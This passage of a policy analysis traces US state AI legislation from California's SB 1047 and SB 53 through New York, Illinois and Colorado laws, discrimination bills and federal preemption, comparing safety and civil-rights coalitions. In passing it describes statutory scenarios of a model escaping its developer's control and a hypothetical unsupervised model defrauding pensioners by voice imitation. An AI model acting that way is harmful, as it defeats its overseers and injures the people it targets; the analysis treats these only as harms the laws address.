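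Some writers on the left did support the bill. Astral Codex Ten quoted favorable articles from two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs, and expressed surprise at them. Nathan Robinson, who edits Current Affairs, wrote that he had once thought most claims about AI's power to disrupt society were hype, but had changed his mind after using the products. By his own account, then, his view of which harms to take seriously changed because of the technology, not because of any work on policy.

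### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models because of their size, regardless of whether anyone used them "in high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The ethics camp also often proposes regulating AI according to how people use it. Astral Codex Ten found Newsom's argument insincere and attributed the veto to wealthy donors' influence on him, but offered only circumstantial evidence.

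Newsom appointed a Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models rather than asking for a law on high-risk uses. This kept the focus on the most advanced models, as in SB 1047. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had spoken against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

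The group reported in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) matches the group's advice with the clauses of Wiener's second bill. The group wanted developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer, as an example of what happens without disclosure. It recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also wanted independent evaluation of models, and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report dangers that are not yet illegal.

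### From liability to disclosure

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses.

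"Catastrophic risk" replaced "critical harm", and the new definition has numbers for people as well as money. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
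- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's higher money threshold matters for some ordinary crimes. Suppose a model working without supervision phones pensioners, imitating their grandchildren's voices, and cheats 20,000 of them out of $30,000 each, or $600 million in total. SB 1047 could have treated this as a critical harm, but the loss is too small for SB 53, and a court might not regard 20,000 phone calls as a single incident. If the same model refused loans to people because of their race, neither text would cover it, however many people it refused.

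Senator Scott Wiener also gave up his attempt to make developers liable for the harm their AI systems cause. His office said in a September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems." The attorney general can still sue a large developer that fails to publish what the law requires, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. The law also sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company can lower its risk of violating it by promising little.

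This change addressed concerns of the governor and at least one developer. In a letter to the Assembly committee, Anthropic praised SB 53 for following the working group's principle of "trust but verify" and for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Anthropic also noted that the bill would legally require what it and several competitors already did voluntarily.

The committee attributes another set of changes to the bill's opponents. The final version of SB 53 dropped the independent audits that an earlier draft had required from 2030, even though the working group had stressed independent evaluation, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally. Instead, they would send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has to keep them confidential. The California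 Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still wanted further changes, including 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it.

One of these amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared smaller companies but didn't satisfy all the critics. The Chamber and its allies objected that small companies can build dangerous models too. The working group's earlier warning against thresholds based on developer size supported their objection.

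The rules on incident reporting followed the working group more closely. A frontier developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger. Members of the public can file reports too. This falls short of the easy complaint route that the ethics camp needs, because the office has to review only the developers' reports, and a job applicant's rejection doesn't count as a critical safety incident.

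#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 followed the working group's suggestion to protect more than reports of lawbreaking. It protects employees of frontier developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. But the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, and the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. SB 1047 had included contractors and unpaid advisers who did such work. The last amendments to SB 53 removed contractors, another change that the committee lists as a concession to opponents. As a result, an outside tester who finds a model helping with a pathogen has less protection than an employee doing the same work.

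The law doesn't change the protections for employees who report discrimination. California already protects employees who report violations of state or federal law, so an engineer who finds a model unlawfully rejecting Black applicants can use the older statute. The industry associations argued that this general law was sufficient for everyone. Wiener and the sponsors added protection for people who warn of a catastrophe, but nobody added it for an engineer who finds a lawful system seriously harming workers.

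#### CalCompute

The ethics camp's language is easiest to find in the clause on the public computing cluster. SB 53 instructs a group of 14 people to plan a cluster to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The group must include three members from labour organisations, three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, four from universities and research laboratories, and four technical experts.

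CalCompute gave Economic Security what it had wanted since 2024, and it also served academics who could not match the computing power of large companies. The University of California, which may end up hosting the cluster, supported the bill. The law reserves places for unions and ethicists in the group that plans CalCompute, but gives them no role in deciding what counts as a catastrophe. The CalCompute section is also weak, because it takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the planning group dissolves once it has delivered its plan.

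Support for CalCompute did not divide neatly by camp either. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association that opposed SB 1047, liked the idea. The Future of Life Institute, the safety group behind the 2023 pause letter, worried that private donations would give large technology companies influence over a public project, and asked for limits on those donations. Many people in the ethics camp would share this criticism. SB 53 nevertheless allows the university to take private donations.

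### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version was stricter than SB 53, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it protected contractors who reported dangers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes the amendments as meant to bring the act closer to California's law, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that they replaced much of the act's text with California's.

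The amended act applies its heaviest duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, as California does. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept some provisions of its own, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

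Illinois restored the independent audit that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

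Arnold and Toner expected both camps to support audits, but this one is designed around the safety camp's concerns. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, which concern catastrophic risk. The engrossed text calls for people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models" but doesn't require knowledge of discrimination or employment law. The final statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as California's law, 50 people and $1 billion, and describes the harms in nearly identical words.

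| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
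| Harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or criminal conduct by a model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | Catastrophic risk, in an act largely rewritten on California's model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
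| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines and audits have not alarmed the largest companies. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the bill gives injured people no right to sue and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. It also applies to very few companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts only a handful of models above the computing threshold in 2026, although it cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

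Another Illinois bill shows how disclosure could replace liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced that February, would have freed developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Both camps have reasons to want developers held liable, so this exchange would be bad for both.

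### How far the two camps converged

A joint coalition backed SB 53. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a safety group. The Assembly committee's list of supporters has more than 50 entries. It includes safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, as well as SEIU California, the state labour federation, Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and Rights4Girls. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women are not on the list, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

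These groups also agreed on instruments, all endorsing a law that requires disclosure and incident reports and protects whistleblowers. A union can reasonably support such a law even if it never covers a union member's complaint, because it establishes that the state may inspect powerful technology companies and because it can be extended later. But the groups agreed on these instruments as the safety camp would use them, where catastrophic risk determines what companies must assess and which incidents they must report.

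SB 53 covers the loss of human control over AI but not bias, even though lawmakers knew about both. The Assembly committee's analysis of the bill lists bias, privacy violations, deepfakes and worker displacement among the risks of frontier models, and notes that these have already had real-world effects. It describes loss of control as less established and still debated by scientists. The bill also excludes any risk from lawful activity by the federal government, so it offers little to people worried about federal surveillance or military uses of AI.

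Encode is the best candidate for an organisation whose priorities changed. It began in 2020, when Sneha Revanur, a high school student in California, organised students against Proposition 25, a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Critics feared that they would reproduce racial bias. Four years later Encode was sponsoring SB 1047. The letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April 2024 dealt with dangerous abilities, cybersecurity and shutting models down. After the veto, Encode's Sunny Gandhi warned of biological weapons and attacks on the power grid and the financial system.

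By 2025 Wiener's office was calling the organisation Encode AI, but the name alone is weak evidence of a change in priorities. Encode had not necessarily lost interest in discrimination, since Goldman was still describing it in July 2024 as a movement for "safe and equitable AI". Its history does show that an organisation from the ethics side can take up the safety camp's concerns and spend real effort on them. Negotiating SB 1047 probably did not cause the change, because Encode was already a sponsor, with a letter about catastrophic capabilities, before most of the bargaining took place. Earlier policy work may have contributed, but so may the release of much more capable models in the years between.

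Astral Codex Ten suggests that the campaign changed relations between the camps in another way, because fighting OpenAI, Google and Meta over SB 1047 weakened a suspicion among many on the left that safety advocates were tools of the technology industry. If so, policy work made an alliance easier by building trust, whether or not either side came to rank harms differently. The blog's author also believed that people worried about near-term and long-term risks had begun to "meet in the middle", but attributed this mainly to what had been learned about AI since 2010.

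After the veto, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front" for a single bill that also dealt with unions' concerns, disinformation and AI ethics. Such a bill would have been a much better test of shared priorities, because each group would have had to defend the others' clauses under pressure from industry. Wiener and his sponsors instead wrote a narrower bill, which passed. Wiener's defence that one bill can't do everything is reasonable, but it depends on members of the coalition also working for bills on other issues, such as algorithmic discrimination.

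## Laws against algorithmic discrimination and who works for them

While California's legislature was considering SB 53, it also had before it AB 1018, an algorithmic discrimination bill that would have regulated software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the Assembly committee that reviewed SB 53, and Wiener voted for her bill in a Senate committee. SB 53 became law in 2025, while AB 1018 died in 2026. Colorado repealed the most ambitious state law of this kind in 2026, before it took effect. Several unions and technology campaigners supported both California bills, but the safety groups behind SB 53 do not appear among AB 1018's registered supporters.

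### How a discrimination law works

Laws against algorithmic discrimination apply when software plays a part in a "consequential decision" about a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* (2025) describes the bill as it stood that July. The bill defined a consequential decision as one that materially affects the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of any of 16 listed items, including employment, housing, health care, insurance, lending and pretrial release. It put duties on the developer that makes the software and the deployer that uses it.

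Suppose a developer sells software that scores prospective tenants, and a large landlord uses it on 2,500 applicants a year. Before selling it, and every year afterwards, the developer would have had to evaluate the software's accuracy and whether it was likely to reject some racial groups more often than others. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor to check that it had followed the law.

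The landlord would have had to tell each applicant in advance that software would help make the decision and which personal characteristics it used. Applicants could have asked to opt out, though the landlord could sometimes have refused if it explained why. The landlord would have had to send a second notice within five days of the decision, and a rejected applicant could have corrected wrong information and appealed. This landlord would also have needed its own auditor, because it screens 7,500 people in three years, above the bill's threshold of 6,000. That auditor would have compared the software's actual results with the developer's predictions and looked for unexpected differences between groups. State and local officials could have sought up to $25,000 for each violation.

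A frontier law also has assessments and audits, but they have little in common with those in a discrimination bill such as AB 1018. SB 53 applies to a model because of the computing power used to train it, regardless of its later use. AB 1018 applied according to how a system was used, so a fairly simple statistical formula could count. A frontier developer has to consider whether its model could contribute to one very large disaster, while the maker of tenant software would have compared many small decisions.

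The two laws also give information to different people. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rules that make AI visible to the state from rules that let an affected person learn about a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. The paper developed this distinction for governments' own use of AI, mainly in North Carolina, but it also applies here. SB 53 mostly informs the state and the public. AB 1018 would have given the rejected tenant something she could use herself. Safety groups do not need an appeal procedure, since the victims of a biological attack cannot appeal against it. Notice, correction and appeal therefore serve only the ethics camp, and the possible common ground is in assessments and audits.

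### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes its central requirement as an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Polis then spent two years urging lawmakers to revise it (Bloomberg Law, *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature*, 2026). Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and the US Justice Department challenged a provision on diversity. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

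The legislature then replaced the law in two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that senators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May and that Polis signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. From January 2027, companies must tell people when they are dealing with software that materially influences a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. The person can then ask for the data the software used, correct factual errors and request a human review.

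The new law drops the bias audits and the duty to prevent discrimination. Victims can still sue under older discrimination laws, and the new law sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers. It also voids contract clauses in which one company promises to cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory use of such software, according to Holland & Knight (2026). But until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

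This change matters because bias usually shows up only across many decisions. Under the new law, a rejected tenant may learn that the software got her income wrong, and a human may reconsider her application. But if the software rejects Black applicants twice as often as white applicants with the same income, she will not find out, and the act no longer requires anyone to check.

### What happened to the California bills

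AB 1018 passed the Assembly by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the bill, compares it to Colorado's original act in *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists more than 80 opponents, including hospitals, banks, insurers, builders, local chambers of commerce and the body that runs the state's courts, while the same office's analysis of SB 53 lists eight. SB 53 regulates a few AI companies, whereas AB 1018 would have affected a large share of the state's employers and many public bodies.

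The University of California supported SB 53 and opposed AB 1018. Its health system expected AB 1018 to cost $42 million at first and about $24 million a year after that. Legislative analysts thought the costs to state agencies, local agencies and the courts could each reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By comparison, the Justice Department estimated it would need about $2 million a year for its work under SB 53.

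Some of the larger estimates had an uncertain basis. The state water board complained that the bill might cover Excel workbooks, and a later version excluded spreadsheets. The prisons department said that it did not use automated decision systems, but listed several tools for assessing offenders that the bill might cover. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state's technology department had concluded that no agency used a high-risk system. If officials did not know which systems they had, they could not confidently estimate the cost of testing them.

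A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce also objected in principle. In a letter quoted in CalMatters' *AB 1018*, it argued that existing law already bans discrimination, whether by a person or a machine. It added that human prejudice can be harder to detect than a biased formula, so a law that makes software too risky to use may leave applicants worse off. This worry is reasonable, but the coalition also wanted to delete the notices, opt-outs and appeals and let companies assess themselves, which would have left outsiders little way to check whether the software was fairer than people. The committee's analysts answered that the bill would add testing to the existing laws and produce records that victims could use in court.

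In September 2025 Bauer-Kahan exempted generative AI systems from the bill and then paused it until the following year. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) quotes her calling the pause a "commitment to getting this critical legislation right". The Orange County Business Council, which opposed the bill, described the next changes in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). The August 2026 version did not require impact assessments or outside audits, and most of a person's rights applied only after an adverse outcome. The council remained opposed because businesses could still face lawsuits and another set of state rules. The Senate did not pass the bill before the session ended, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

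Independent audits thus disappeared from both SB 53 and AB 1018. California's politicians do not reject audits in every field, since in September 2026 Newsom signed a law that requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Each camp had lost audits from its own bill, so a joint campaign for them would have been a natural next step.

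Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. It revised SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which he had vetoed in 2025. Under the new law, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output, and the employer must tell the worker that it used the system. The law also bars employers from using such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punishing them for it. Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, calls the ban on firing by AI alone the first in the country.

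Unions supplied the political pressure. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that they wanted nine AI bills that year and said Newsom's decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven. The bills' sponsors included the state labour federation and unions for nurses, actors, lorry drivers and communications workers. Most safety groups have no comparable bloc of members whose votes a governor might want. SB 947 does much less than AB 1018 would have, because it covers only discipline and dismissal. It would not help someone rejected by software for a job or a home.

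### The federal bill and the July 2026 letter

Civil rights groups want Congress to go further than either state. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law champions the *AI Civil Rights Act*, a bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke have reintroduced but Congress has not passed. It would ban discrimination by AI in fields such as housing, jobs, credit, health care and criminal justice. Independent auditors would examine high-impact systems before and after companies put them into use. Individuals, states and federal regulators could all enforce the law.

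On 16 July 2026, thirty organisations sent similar demands to a commission of House Democrats working on AI policy. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), they asked for mandatory bias testing, including independent audits, and limits on how companies collect and keep personal data. They wanted the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to enforce the law, and victims to be able to sue. They also asked for money to retrain workers and opposed preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

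Their main legal demand concerned disparate impact liability. Under this doctrine, a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful if it falls much more heavily on a protected group and the organisation using it cannot justify it. For example, hiring software might reject anyone with a two-year gap in employment, including many mothers who had stopped work to raise children. These women could challenge the rule even if nobody intended to exclude women, and the employer would have to show that the job required an unbroken work history.

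The doctrine is especially important for AI because a model can learn a discriminatory pattern that nobody chose. The signatories warned that the Trump administration was trying to eliminate disparate impact liability, which would force victims to prove intent. They argued that this would discourage companies from testing their software for bias, since a company that never looks for it can more easily deny intending it. Congress could prevent this by writing the doctrine into a statute on AI.

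None of the letter's demands concerns weapons, loss of control or catastrophic risk. One signatory, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also lobbies for rules on the most advanced models, but nearly all the others are unions, civil rights groups and digital rights groups. Data & Society also signed. The letter combines audits with a right to sue and demands on behalf of workers, so it is broader than the routine of technical audits that Brian Chen, Data & Society's policy director, had feared.

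### Who registered support for each bill

The two campaigns can be compared directly because California's bill analyses list each bill's supporters. The AB 1018 analysis lists that bill's supporters as of 8 September 2025, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists SB 53's as of the following day.

| | SB 53 | AB 1018 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Economic Security California Action, Encode, Secure AI Project | SEIU California, TechEquity Action |
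| Registered supporters | 48 | 57 |
| Supported both bills | 7 | 7 |
| Supported only this bill | 41 | 50 |
| Registered opponents | 8 | More than 80 |

The seven organisations on both lists are SEIU California, the state labour federation, TechEquity Action, Economic Security California Action, Oakland Privacy, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. Tech Oversight California supported SB 53 and the Tech Oversight Project supported AB 1018, so the number is eight if they are the same organisation.

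No AI safety group is among the seven. The Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Policy and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative registered support only for SB 53. Both sponsors of AB 1018 supported SB 53, but of SB 53's three sponsors, only Economic Security supported AB 1018, while Encode and the Secure AI Project registered no position on it. Most groups on the ethics side supported only AB 1018. Consumer Reports, EPIC, the Greenlining Institute and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area supported that bill but are not on the list for SB 53.

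The bills' opponents overlapped far more. Seven of the eight organisations against SB 53 also opposed AB 1018, among them the state Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. This is partly to be expected, since general business lobbies have reason to take a position on any bill that regulates their members. Still, a lobbyist who opposed both bills would mostly have faced different supporters each time.

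Registration shows that an organisation was willing to tell the legislature its position publicly, but not how hard it worked. SEIU sponsored AB 1018 and presumably put far more effort into it than many of the bill's other supporters, but each counts as one name. An organisation missing from a list did not necessarily disapprove of the bill. The lists are also imperfect. Transparency Coalition.ai is listed as a supporter of AB 1018 in an April 2025 analysis but is missing from the September list. The Assembly committee's list of SB 53 supporters has a few more names than the Senate list published two days earlier.

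No safety group registered as an opponent of AB 1018, so safety groups seem to have ignored the bill rather than resisted it.

### Separate priorities or a division of labour

One explanation is that safety groups care less about discrimination than about catastrophe and spend their time accordingly. Another is that the camps are allies with few staff, so safety groups take the frontier bills, civil rights groups and unions take the discrimination bills, and each trusts the other to do its part. Wiener's remark that one bill can't do everything fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the ethics camp would also find the narrow definition of harm in SB 53 easier to accept.

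Under both explanations, safety groups would spend most of their working hours on frontier bills. The explanations differ on how likely the groups are to do favours that take little time. Allies too busy to help draft an impact assessment can usually still sign a letter, mention each other's bills to legislators, warn each other about damaging amendments and refuse deals that would sacrifice a partner's bill. Groups with separate priorities have less reason to do any of this.

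The division-of-labour explanation fits SEIU and TechEquity, which led one campaign and endorsed the other. It also fits Economic Security, which did the reverse. But a shortage of staff does not easily explain why no safety group endorsed AB 1018, when Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, managed to support both bills.

Encode's absence from AB 1018's supporters is the hardest to explain by a shortage of staff. The group began by campaigning against pretrial algorithms, which the July 2025 version of the bill would have covered. The courts warned that they could lose all their pretrial assessment tools under the bill. Encode was busy sponsoring SB 53 that summer, but adding its name to AB 1018 would have been a small task on a subject it knew well. The exemption for generative AI doesn't explain why safety groups stayed away either. Bauer-Kahan added it in September, and no safety group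 was on the list of supporters in April, when the bill still covered such systems.

Other explanations are less damaging. Bauer-Kahan's allies may never have asked safety groups for help. A safety group may have thought its endorsement would add nothing on housing or employment law. SB 53's sponsors might also have wanted to avoid antagonizing hospitals and banks that had no objection to their own bill. That tactical choice would be compatible with real concern about discrimination.

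The ethics camp's agenda also suggests that the two camps have separate priorities. Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues' *Our Tech, Our Future* contains seven essays by civil rights leaders, on hiring, disability, data centres, immigration surveillance, Latino communities, state law and voting. None is about catastrophic risk. This is hardly surprising, because these leaders' organisations represent people who already face discrimination, but it means that safety groups can't assume ethics groups are working on their concerns either.

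On this evidence, separate priorities explain the behaviour of most organisations on both sides, while a few unions and technology campaigners practise something like a division of labour. The evidence comes mainly from one state in one year, but better records exist. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report which bills they lobbied on, so researchers could check whether any safety group worked on AB 1018 without registering. Emails between the two campaigns would show whether anyone asked for help and what answer they got. Researchers could also look at what safety groups do after hiring more people. If a shortage of staff is the real constraint, a group that doubles in size should start doing at least some work on discrimination.

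The most useful records would date from August 2026, when AB 1018 lost its independent audits. Safety groups had seen SB 53 lose its independent audits a year earlier. If any of them called senators to defend the audits in AB 1018, they were acting as allies on a bill that otherwise offered them almost nothing.

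## Coalitions in the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Since 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. Most of their proposals threatened both frontier AI laws and discrimination laws, which gave the ethics and safety camps a reason to cooperate that California's separate bills had not. But safety groups also had an incentive to accept federal rules on catastrophic risk in return for letting Congress override state laws on other harms. Two members of Congress offered something close to this bargain in June 2026.

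### The moratorium, the defence bill and the executive order

The first and broadest attempt at preemption was in a 2025 budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, and spared only laws that supporters saw as "facilitating" the technology. Colorado could not have enforced its discrimination law, and SB 53, which California passed a few months later, would have had no effect. The moratorium's supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

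Gage's *AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, credits resistance to federal preemption to a "horseshoe coalition", named for the way the two ends of the political spectrum bend towards each other. On the left it included Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, and on the right Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 290 state lawmakers had also opposed preemption. Warren and Bannon did not come to oppose preemption by working together on practical policy such as audit rules.

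By November, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but state legislators, attorneys general and members of both parties objected, and the text released on 7 December left it out.

Four days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one pressured states instead. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The next day, civil rights organisations objected in a joint statement that the order would undermine states' ability to protect their residents (Lawyers' Committee, 2025). Senators Murphy and Schatz introduced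 a bill to repeal it (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*).

Federal officials kept looking for other ways to override state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could already override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, the privacy group that had supported AB 1018, opposed each of these moves, arguing that neither the president nor the commission can displace state law. Only Congress could clearly do so, and it had already refused twice.

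### The line between development and deployment

The next proposal offered the states' defenders something in return. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that Trahan was motivated by Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The sponsors praised several states' work in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, but argued that AI's risks cross state lines.

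The draft copied much of SB 53 and its successors into federal law, including published safety frameworks and incident reports. It added outside auditors licensed by a federal office and let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for what companies publish. State attorneys general could help enforce the rules, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million a day. The draft also required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a "substantial factor". In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

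"Development" meant what a developer does before deploying a model, including choosing the aims of training, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate deployment, meaning how companies distribute, sell and use a finished model. They could also keep laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights and privacy laws, and injured people could still sue under the common law.

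Suppose a landlord's AI model rejects Black applicants more often than white ones with the same income. Under the draft, the state could still pursue the landlord for discrimination. But it probably could not require the developer to test the model for racial bias before release, because that rule would regulate development. Testing by developers was central to AB 1018 and to Colorado's original law, so the draft would have blocked one of the ethics camp's main demands while preserving civil rights law.

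Opponents argued that the two stages could not be separated in practice. In a letter of 18 June, published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), nearly 140 signatories wrote that the only way to stop a model doing something dangerous is to train it not to. They argued that a state that forbids chatbots to explain how to make a bioweapon is therefore, in effect, regulating training. They made the same argument about models that produce child sexual abuse material or deny loans because of race. They also cited a recent California bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from deploying or operating systems that pose certain risks to children. Critics had still complained that the bill would force companies to change how they train their models.

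"Only" is too strong, because a company can also filter a model's answers, restrict who may use it or refuse to sell it for certain purposes. The signatories anticipated part of this objection by citing the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which they read as treating filters as a weak last line of defence. SB 53 requires large developers to publish documents of this kind, and the signatories used them to argue for keeping laws on discriminatory lending as well as bioweapons.

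Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", reached a similar conclusion from case law. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it is uncertain how courts would read it. But in comparable cases, judges have looked at what a state law does in practice. The Supreme Court, for example, held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state chatbot law would be preempted if a company could realistically obey it only by retraining the model. Bullock thought the exemption for deployment would still protect some laws that affect training indirectly.

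The signatories worried even more that an attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case rather than spend years litigating the meaning of "development" against some of the world's richest companies.

### Which state laws were at risk

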